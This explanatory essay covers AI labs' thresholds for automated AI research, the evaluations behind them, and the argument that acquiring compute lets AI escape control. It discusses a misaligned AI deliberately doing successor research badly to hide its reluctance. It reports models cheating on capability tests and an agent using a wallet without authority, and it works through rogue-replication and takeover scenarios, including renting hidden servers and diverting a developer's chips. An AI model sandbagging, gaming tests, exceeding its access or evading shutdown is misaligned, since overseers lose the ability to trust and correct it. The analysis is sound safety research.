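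The same AI labour could also go into safety research, so safeguards could keep pace with faster progress. But a company racing its rivals has a reason to put most of that labour into capability. Safety research may also be harder to automate, because it is often difficult to tell whether a safeguard works until something tries to defeat it.

### Whether a misaligned system would build its successor

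Misalignment might also slow self-improvement. If nobody knows how to give a new model the intended goals, a misaligned AI system cannot be confident that its successor will share its own goals, and a more capable successor with different goals could be a worse rival to it than people are. The system might therefore refuse to do the research, or deliberately do it badly. Self-improvement would then stall until people or AI systems had learned how to align successors.

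This reasoning applies only to systems with lasting goals that a successor could threaten. A model that cares only about its current task has no reason to hold back, and neither does one that simply does what its developers ask. Self-modification in the strict sense may also be safer for the system than training a new model from scratch. An agent that rewrites only its tools doesn't change its weights, so it probably keeps most of whatever goals it has.

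Even a system that feared its successor might build it. Suppose it estimates a 30% chance that the successor will share its goals. If its developer plans to replace it within months regardless, refusing might leave only a 5% chance that those goals survive, so it does better to cooperate and try to influence the result. Competition between companies gives it another reason to cooperate, since holding back would not stop a rival's system from going ahead. The objection is weaker for a commercial model that its developer will retire within a year than for a system that is secure in its position and in no hurry.

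Open refusal would also reveal that something was wrong, so a reluctant system would probably hide its reluctance by deliberately producing poor results. Its developers might conclude that the research was just difficult. They would have more time, but they would be working with a system that was already misaligned and better at AI research than they knew.

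## How developers test for automated AI research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set thresholds for AI that does AI research. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored below the provisional mark for the lower of the company's two thresholds. Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached its threshold, but the evaluator METR thought it plausible that they had. Developers used to rule the ability out when models failed certain tests, but models now pass most of those tests, so it has become difficult to judge whether they have reached a threshold.

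### What the thresholds require

| Threshold | What has to be true | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Effect on staff |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, for several months | Ability or pace |
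| Anthropic | Models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Ability or pace |
| Google, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Pace |
| Google, automation | The model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Ability |

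The thresholds differ most in how much faster research has to become. Tripling a company's pace of progress for a year would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level. It would probably also reach Google's acceleration level, though Google defines that level with the word "substantially" and gives no number.

The companies also plan different responses to these thresholds. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans to have several safeguards ready by the time its models reach the threshold, including much stronger security and AI-checked records of all critical development work. It commits to delaying a model only in certain circumstances, such as when every competitor at that level can make a strong safety case and Anthropic can't yet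 do the same.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains what doubling the pace of AI progress means. Suppose a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, so the gain that year would be 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

Anthropic has repeatedly revised its threshold for automated AI research. It added the threshold in October 2024 and split it in March 2025 into two levels: the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and a dramatic acceleration of progress. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy and described the acceleration as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers could take that to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic clarified that the phrase refers to doubling the pace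 at which AI capabilities improve.

The July revision addressed a harder case, in which AI doubles the speed of research but new ideas have become twice as hard to find, so progress continues at its old pace. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might well continue without speeding up. That suits a threshold meant to detect a runaway feedback loop, but it also means that a company could hand most of its research over to AI and remain below the threshold.

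Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He argues that they should honour it even then, because people under pressure to release a model will find reasons why the rule shouldn't apply. The July revision fixed an ambiguity, and Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define precisely, but the revision took effect only a week before Anthropic assessed its models for its August risk report.

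### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes five tests of self-improvement. One uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, which experienced researchers had taken hours or days to fix. OpenAI chose debugging because bugs waste computing power and delay results, and because it expects skill at finding them to be an early sign of wider research ability.

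Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41 bugs. That was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol but at most nine bugs short of OpenAI's indicative threshold for High. With so few bugs in the test, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, so the result doesn't show that Astra was far from the threshold.

The other tests cover different parts of the work:

- Writing fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware.
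- Speeding up the training of a small language model on one graphics chip. The score is the fraction of the original training time that the model saves. The best human solution saves about 72%.
- Improving a small open model after its main training, within five hours. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means matching the version that the small model's own developers had tuned to follow instructions.
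- Solving 72 data-science problems of the kind that people enter competitions to solve.

Astra did well on the first and beat GPT-5.6 Sol on the second. OpenAI cautions that success with a small training run doesn't show that a model could design and operate one at the scale of a leading model.

All five tests have a clear score, and most have short time limits. None requires a model to decide which research is worth doing. They also give only indirect evidence about the High level, which concerns how much a model helps OpenAI's researchers compared with 2024. Read literally, that level's comparison to having a mid-career engineer as an assistant is close to how people at AI companies already describe working with AI, so measuring that help directly might put Astra closer to High than the debugging score suggests. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so these scores may understate what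 its current models can do.

### Anthropic's move from tests to surveys

Anthropic used to rely on similar tests to rule out its threshold. If a model failed tasks that an automated researcher would need to do, Anthropic could safely conclude that it couldn't do the whole job. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, passed most of the tests. Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

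For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five people did not choose "unlikely" at first. Anthropic contacted these five and later said they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model. In its risk report that month, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

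METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It raised several problems with the survey:

- The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.
- The survey told staff that it was a main input for ruling the danger in or out, and asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see".
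- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could have put pressure on them to give a lower estimate.
- Only 16 people took part.

METR also found that Anthropic had recorded a "no" for one person who had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

Anthropic had tried to show that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. METR's most important objection was that research could become dangerously fast well before full automation, for example if AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people only chose the direction. METR therefore relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the absence of credible accounts of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field after months of public use. This evidence is reassuring about Opus 4.6, but a company doesn't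 have months of public use to draw on when deciding whether to release a model, or when it keeps one for its own staff.

By then Anthropic had tested a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in the same way. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in April, the model passed every mark that Anthropic equated with four or eight hours of a person's work, and two of the three set at 40 hours. In one task it cheated by moving the computation outside the part of the program that Anthropic timed, and in another it found the test data and trained on them. Anthropic left out the invalid results and no longer treated the tests as evidence that a model was below the threshold.

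This time 18 people answered the survey. One thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that talking with the respondents would have lowered these estimates, but did not do so. It concluded that the model was below the threshold, mainly because staff used it every day and it did not seem close to replacing them. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

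In one example, after improving a program's speed, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, looking for a lucky measurement. The program typically took about 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded one run of 7.473 microseconds as a new best. In another example, it gave two confident, contradictory answers about how Anthropic's software worked, when one quick test would have settled the question. A human researcher who behaved this way would need close supervision. However, these examples were selected, and they do not show how often such mistakes happen or how much they slow research down.

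### Productivity and the pace of progress

Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. This did not mean AI was improving four times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments, and each further gain is harder to find.

Anthropic calculated that a fourfold rise in productivity would make progress less than twice as fast. It estimated that productivity would have to reach about 40 times its level without AI to double the pace. If the pace of progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, that power is about 0.19, since 40^0.19 is about 2, and a fourfold rise would make progress about 1.3 times as fast.

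The answer depends heavily on that power, which nobody has measured well. In their model of self-improvement, Davidson and Houlden assumed that 900 times as much research labour would speed up progress 15 times, which implies a power of about 0.4. At that power, a fourfold rise makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, and a rise of less than sixfold is enough to double its speed. Anthropic's survey result could therefore be far below the threshold or quite close to it.

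Anthropic also measured the pace of progress directly. It combined scores from hundreds of tests into one index, then drew one trend line through its earlier models and another through its recent ones. The recent line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where it began. Most of that range exceeds the doubling that Anthropic set as its threshold, although few tests were hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely on the index.

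The threshold also requires that the faster pace plausibly comes from AI, and Anthropic said this condition was not met. After interviewing the people responsible, it concluded that the gains came from human discoveries made without much help from earlier models. It also investigated early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, and found that the contributions were real but smaller or less independent than people had thought. Anthropic may well be right, but it could not publish the details because they were commercially sensitive. Outsiders can therefore see that progress sped up, but they have to take the explanation largely on trust.

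The amount of code produced is an even weaker measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that lines of code per engineer per day had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. AI can write a long program where a short one would do, and more code gives people more to check.

### Why people misjudge how much AI helps

Researchers' estimates of their own productivity can be badly wrong, as METR showed in a trial published in July 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%.

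The developers in the trial may have remembered how quickly the AI wrote code and forgotten the time they spent waiting for, checking and correcting it. Waiting also feels less tiring than working. The trial tested tools from early 2025, so its 19% figure doesn't apply to current models. The developers' mistaken impressions matter more because they show that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. This is why METR doubted that Anthropic's employees could give accurate answers about Opus 4.6.

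METR began a second trial later in 2025 and described the results in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) and an accompanying article. Programmers from the first trial now seemed to work about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, so the trial probably missed the work where AI helped most.

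This problem will probably get worse as AI becomes more useful, because it will be harder to find people willing to work without it and researchers will learn less from trials of this kind. An AI company could require its own staff to work without AI for a few weeks, but they would work more slowly than its competitors' staff.

### Time horizons and their limits

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is based on a model's performance on tasks rather than on people's impressions. It is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

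To calculate it, METR first finds out how long each task takes people, by timing them or estimating. It then gives the tasks to a model several times each and fits an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of a task, the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

The constant k measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. As Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains, METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve. If the 50% horizon is 10 hours and k is 0.87, the 80% horizon is about 2 hours. The 80% horizon is more useful for deciding which tasks to give a model without checking its work.

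A horizon of 10 hours refers to how long the tasks would take a person, not how long the model can work, and the model may finish them in minutes. The tasks are mostly software tasks with clear instructions and a definite way to tell success from failure. Much research has neither, so a model with this horizon may not be able to do every job that takes a person 10 hours.

Estimates of the longest horizons are very uncertain because METR has few tasks long enough to test them. In January 2026 it raised the number of tasks that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. If the longest tasks take 16 hours and a model completes 80% of those, its 50% horizon is longer than any task in the set, so METR has to extend the curve beyond its data. The estimate is then about 79 hours if the curve's steepness, k, is 0.87, but about 42 hours if k is 1.44. When a model succeeds at almost everything, the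 results provide very little evidence about which value is right.

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a wide range of 6 to 98 hours. Three months later, The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported that METR also had difficulty measuring the next model. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in a preliminary evaluation and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on background information and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic.

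In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that abilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks would help, but they are slow and expensive to produce. Timing five experts on a month-long task requires five months of skilled work, and models may have improved considerably by the time the task is ready.

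### Research judgement

Many of the weaknesses that testers describe involve poor judgement. METR saw Mythos 5 choose poor measures of success and prioritise the wrong information on an open-ended research task. Outside testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five main insights. They estimated that this would take an experienced engineer between several days and a week. The model missed the fifth insight partly because it judged its own ideas badly and tested its hypotheses too little, though the testers also gave it little time.

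*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement by asking models to choose between two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, 60% is just distinguishable from guessing.

Newer models did no better. In Sarah Wang's November 2026 rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two other models scored close to chance, even though general ability had improved so much in the meantime. However, experts disagree with one another about proposals, and the project a panel prefers may not be the one that would have succeeded. Someone would have to carry out both projects in each pair to find out.

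AI does much better at research when it can measure its success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Each fault already had a test, so an agent could try a method, see the score and try again.

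Poor judgement may slow automated research less than human research. Someone who can run three experiments a month has to choose them well, while thousands of AI agents can try many bad ideas as long as each trial takes little compute and the score is reliable. But no company can repeat a large training run thousands of times, and safety researchers often lack a reliable way to score results.

### The assessments of August to November 2026

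Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered its models as of 15 July, including Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic saw signs that automated research was accelerating. Anthropic said AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress, but SiliconANGLE quotes it as being "less confident in this assessment" than before.

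CoBench tests whether a model can find the underlying causes of problems that Anthropic's researchers have already solved. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, and thought that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%.

Model 2 scored well below the 85% threshold on CoBench. Mythos 5 scored lower than its predecessor, although METR had found it generally better than an early version of Mythos Preview at hard software tasks. Differences of a few points on CoBench may therefore mean little. The 85% threshold is also a judgement, since no one has yet seen a model that could replace the staff.

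Anthropic gave METR a private version of its Risk Report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold. These findings are compatible because Anthropic treats the threshold as an early warning and does not expect a catastrophe as soon as a model crosses it.

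On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Patel reported from METR's work at Anthropic that the pace on well-defined tasks had doubled. This resembles Anthropic's threshold but is not the same measure, because Anthropic compares the overall pace with that of a period when AI contributed little to research, and AI helps most on well-defined tasks.

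METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what to make of it. This was still an improvement on May, when Anthropic could block METR's review altogether. METR can now disclose when Anthropic removes something and whether its findings depend on it. Outsiders know that two well-informed groups found the question hard to decide, but they can't examine the evidence themselves.

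### Early warnings or records of the past

A threshold based on the pace of progress registers a change late. The improvement that led to Mythos Preview, for example, reflected work done with earlier models, and Anthropic noted that Mythos Preview's own effect would only show up in later models. If AI suddenly became much better at research, measured progress would speed up only after the company had used that AI to build one or more new models.

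Publication adds further delay. METR published its judgement of Anthropic's July models 16 weeks after the assessment date. If the pace of progress had doubled, Anthropic could have made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it would previously have made in about 32. Anthropic's definition allows it to act on a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed, which would give more notice if the company were willing to rely on a forecast.

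How much warning a doubling in the pace of progress gives also depends on how much faster progress must become before it is dangerous. Anthropic is most acutely concerned about a gain of between a thousandfold and ten billionfold in one year, in the combined effect of computing power and better algorithms. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, as in Anthropic's example, a thousandfold gain is a little more than three normal years of progress (9 × 9 × 9 = 729). A doubling, which is two years of progress in one, is therefore fairly close to the lower end of the range. It is much further from the upper end, which is between ten and eleven years of progress in one.

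OpenAI's Critical level would arguably come too late. Its pace condition requires a new generation of models about every four weeks for several months. After four months, OpenAI would have built about four generations, each of which would have taken about 20 weeks in 2024. It would have made roughly 80 weeks of progress at the 2024 pace before the condition was clearly met, and the models doing the research by then would be much stronger than the one that began the acceleration.

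OpenAI's definition of Critical partly answers this, because it also covers a superhuman research scientist, even before any acceleration appears. The High level is also meant to give OpenAI time to prepare. But METR's objection to Anthropic's February argument applies here too. AI that carried out all the experiments while people chose the direction might speed up research enormously without being a superhuman scientist. OpenAI would then depend on the High level for warning, and its evidence about whether a model has reached High comes largely from tests that may soon be too easy.

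METR has recommended that Anthropic track figures that could change earlier, such as the efficiency of its algorithms and how much it spends on different inputs to research. Efficiency is still a result of research, but a company can measure it between releases, and spending might change even sooner. A shift in spending from hiring researchers to running AI agents would show that a company's managers already expected the agents to do the work, regardless of its published test results.

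## The argument that acquiring compute is the decisive threshold

A developer can shut down an AI system that runs only on the developer's own machines. If the system could get machines of its own, people might be unable to switch it off, and it could run more copies of itself. Some writers therefore see this as the point at which people could lose control of AI. At current prices, renting enough hardware to keep a system running would be quite cheap, but growing large enough to threaten anyone would be much harder.

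### What counts as acquiring compute

An AI system acquires compute when it gets hardware or running time that no one granted it. It can do this by renting it, breaking in, or persuading a person to provide it. The hardware can be the developer's own. For example, a coding agent that has permission to use eight chips and quietly runs a job on 800 has acquired compute.

This differs from three related events:

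- **Autonomous replication** has several parts, and acquiring compute is only one of them. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, also includes copying the model's weights to new servers and adapting to attempts to shut it down. The agent that took 800 chips to finish one job faster has not replicated.
- **Theft of a model's weights** by people leaves the model itself with nothing it has acquired, since the thieves supply the machines. It could still give the model a start, because its developer can no longer switch off every copy.
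- **A developer's own spending** has people's approval. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Ownership makes no difference here, because cloud partners own virtually all the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains.

### From one machine to a population

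The argument runs as follows:

1. People can switch off an AI system that runs only on machines they control.
2. A system with machines that people cannot find or reach would survive the attempt.
3. More machines would let it run more copies, working in parallel.
4. The copies could earn or take the means to get still more machines.
5. A large enough population of copies could overpower people.

In 2024, METR described this kind of danger as the "rogue replication" threat model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, describes the result as a self-sustaining population of agents that keeps running after its original task ends, without anyone's authorisation. The agents might be spread across many organisations' systems, with nobody able to shut them all down.

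Barnett thinks stopping a dangerous system of this kind could be extraordinarily difficult. He cites a RAND report on extreme measures, such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics on the ground with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even these might fail, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

The argument mainly concerns misalignment. A person who wants to misuse a model can supply its compute, so the model doesn't need to acquire any. Even if every step of the argument is right, it covers only some of the ways a catastrophe could happen.

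### Why an AI system might seek compute

The five steps assume that a system would try to get machines of its own. The usual reason for expecting this is that computing power helps with almost any goal. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It can't win while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it and to spread copies of itself to other places. It needs computing power to choose its moves, and it could spend money on chess books and tutors. Omohundro concludes that even this innocent goal would motivate the robot to break into computers and rob banks.

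In *The superintelligent will*, Bostrom (2012) generalized the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these are useful for nearly all of those final goals.

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a resource can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it, let alone to a catastrophic degree. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Omohundro's chess robot robs banks because it values nothing except chess. Omohundro allows for other values, since he describes the drives as tendencies that operate unless explicitly contradicted. The disagreement is therefore largely about how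 reliably training gives a system other values that restrain it.

Current models sometimes take resources without permission, though on a small scale. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that an OpenAI research model, trying to finish a task, used a test-currency wallet it had no authority to use. But METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, that it knew of no agent outside artificial scenarios that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. So far, these unauthorised uses of resources look more like cutting corners on a task than like the chess robot's behaviour.

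Others have tried to settle the question with mathematics. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, modelled an agent that divides its resources among regions of the world and can use those resources to generate more. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asked what a rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. Gallow found that such an agent would be biased towards preserving its desires and leaving less to chance, but doubts that seeking power is a convergent goal.

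Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the thesis that they will. Power is useful for most goals, but it is often impossible to say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a system that wanted to solve equations would gain more from 60 servers than from a senior official's trust, while the reverse would be true of a system that wanted to change a law. Tarsney finds the thesis more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If so, it is little help in predicting whether a system would rent a few dozen servers, which is the first step in the argument about compute.

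A person could also simply instruct a model to spread. The ability would then be dangerous whatever the model's own goals were.

### Many copies

The best-known case for the last step is Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky argues that even AI systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together, whereas Bostrom and others had imagined machines far more intelligent than people.

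Karnofsky's example is an AI system that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the hardware used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and could find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

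*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) later gave a smaller estimate, that OpenAI had enough hardware for tens of millions of "digital workers", but only on a narrow set of tasks. Models can do many more tasks now, and OpenAI has more hardware, so Karnofsky's figure no longer seems far-fetched. That figure still depends on each copy being able to do a whole person's work.

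The essay supports compute acquisition as a threshold less than it first seems to. In Karnofsky's main scenario, people create most of the AI copies themselves because doing so is profitable. The systems need only a secure "headquarters" to work from, such as servers that human allies rent for them, and this could require only a modest amount of compute. It would be dangerous because people couldn't shut it down and because huge numbers of AI systems elsewhere would be ready to cooperate. Karnofsky explicitly assumes that cooperation to ask what would follow from it.

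### What $1 million a month would rent

Rental prices give a rough idea of how much compute an AI system could rent. In mid-October 2026, Nvidia's H100 chip averaged $2.74 an hour in an index of actual rentals, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Newer chips cost more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for the B200 at the end of November.

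Data centres commonly group these chips in machines of eight. At $2.74 per chip per hour, an eight-chip machine costs about $16,000 a month (8 chips × 730 hours × $2.74).

| Chip and price per hour | Eight-chip machine, per month | Machines for $1 million a month | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, actual rentals, $2.74 | $16,000 | about 62 | about 500 |
| H100, advertised, $3.53 | $20,600 | about 49 | about 390 |
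| B200, $9.52 | $55,600 | about 18 | about 144 |

Anthropic, a leading developer, probably had the equivalent of more than 1 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. That is at least 2,000 times as many as $1 million a month would rent. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, or about $3.3 billion a month.

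Survival is far cheaper for an AI than matching a developer. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, according to gpu-cost.pages.dev's *NVIDIA H100 SXM rental price per hour* (2026), so a machine with eight of them holds 640 gigabytes and a full copy needs two machines. Renting both costs about $32,000 a month, which many small businesses could afford. At that price, $1 million would pay for 31 copies for a month, and because each loaded copy can work on many tasks at once, they could do the work of many more agents.

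### Whether the copies could pay for themselves

A population of copies can grow only if it earns more than it costs to run. Suppose each machine costs $16,000 a month, and the copies on it earn $20,000 and spend all of it on machines. The population would then grow by 25% a month. Starting from 62 machines, it would reach about 900 after a year and about 13,000 after two. Those 13,000 machines would contain roughly 105,000 chips, about a tenth of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

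If each machine brought in $15,000 instead, the population would shrink to 29 machines within a year. Growth also depends on how many machines people shut down. At an income of $20,000 per machine, losing a fifth of the machines each month would stop growth, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.

A small difference in income or losses can therefore determine whether a population dies out or keeps growing. Defenders could prevent growth without finding every machine, but they might have to keep searching indefinitely, because a surviving group could start growing again if its income rose or the search slackened.

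### Competition from legitimate AI

Copies selling honest work would face falling prices and competition from AI systems whose owners have more money, better hardware and no need to hide. The cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. If the price of the copies' work fell at the same rate, it would drop by about 19% a month, and the 25% profit in the example would disappear in about a month.

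The copies could avoid this by becoming more efficient as fast as their rivals, but that would be difficult without a developer's resources. Barnett estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running one takes only a few. At $2.74 an hour each, 10,000 chips cost about $20 million a month. A system with a few hundred chips could improve the software around itself but probably couldn't train a successor that kept up. It could switch to a newer model that someone had released, though that model might not share its goals.

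A population of rogue AI agents could grow and still become less important if the industry's capacity to run agents grew faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, or almost 14% a month. At that rate, a rogue population growing 10% a month would make up a smaller share of the world's AI agents each month.

This objection is much weaker if the copies make their money from crime. Income from fraud or extortion depends on how well victims protect themselves, and doesn't necessarily fall when legitimate AI gets cheaper. The objection also depends on legitimate AI already being widespread. Karnofsky thinks the situation could be more dangerous if people had created few AI systems, because a rogue system would then have little competition for server space.

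### Scarce hardware and customer checks

Money may not be enough to get hardware when demand exceeds supply. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Short-term capacity had sold out for every type of chip, and customers who had it would not give it up. A shortage like this would be a serious obstacle to renting thousands of machines, but a much smaller one to renting two.

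Providers can also ask who their customers are, and an AI system has no legal identity. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, so their checks could have a wide effect. But the survey of advertised H100 prices covered 34 providers, and an AI system would need only one to accept it. People could also rent the machines on its behalf, as Karnofsky suggests, so that the paperwork looked normal.

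A larger population is harder to hide because it needs more accounts, payments and helpers. If it relies on 50 separate arrangements, each with a 2% chance of discovery in any month, the chance that people discover at least one that month is about 64%. How much damage a discovery does depends on whether it leads investigators to the other arrangements.

Both obstacles weaken as costs fall. According to Epoch AI, the 13-fold annual drop in the cost of a given level of performance is faster than the price of computing power has ever fallen, so cheaper chips can't explain all of it. If the drop continued, a system that costs $32,000 a month to run today would cost about $2,500 a month a year from now. A system of the same ability would also need less hardware, which would make it easier to overlook.

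Open-weight models remove another barrier, since nobody has to steal them and they don't have to escape. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities in October 2026. If the lag is similar for acquiring compute, anyone may be able to download a model with this ability little more than half a year after a developer finds it in a closed model.

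### Surviving and taking over

An AI system could run on hidden machines for years without gaining power over anyone. Barnett accepts that some replicating systems might spread widely while still being far from able to cause large-scale harm. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* similarly argues that even a system that easily escaped a completely reckless developer would have to be very capable to outcompete humanity and take over.

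Karnofsky replies that a hidden population of AIs could use its time to recruit allies, develop weapons and infiltrate other computers. All of these require abilities besides acquiring compute. More machines would let the system do more of what it can already do, but a thousand copies of a model that can't design a weapon may be no closer to designing one. Acquiring compute is therefore not enough by itself to cause a catastrophe.

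Acquiring compute is more plausibly a bottleneck, because a system that wanted to take over would probably need machines that people could not switch off. But Redwood Research points out that a capable model could gradually sabotage computer security or safety research while its developer was using it as intended. Such a model might do enormous damage without acquiring any compute.

Survival does reduce people's ability to correct a mistake. If a developer discovers that a model on its own servers is dangerous, it can shut the model down. Once copies are running on machines that nobody can find, people have to deal with any danger that appears later in some other way.

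### Machines inside the developer's data centres

A system might gain more by misusing its developer's hardware than by renting its own. One-thousandth of a fleet of 1 million H100s is 1,000 chips, which would cost about $2 million a month to rent. A system that diverted them wouldn't have to pay rent or satisfy a provider, and the model's weights would already be nearby. If it could divert many more, it might be able to train a successor, which a population of systems running on a few hundred rented chips could not do.

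METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. In its *Progress Report*, METR judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

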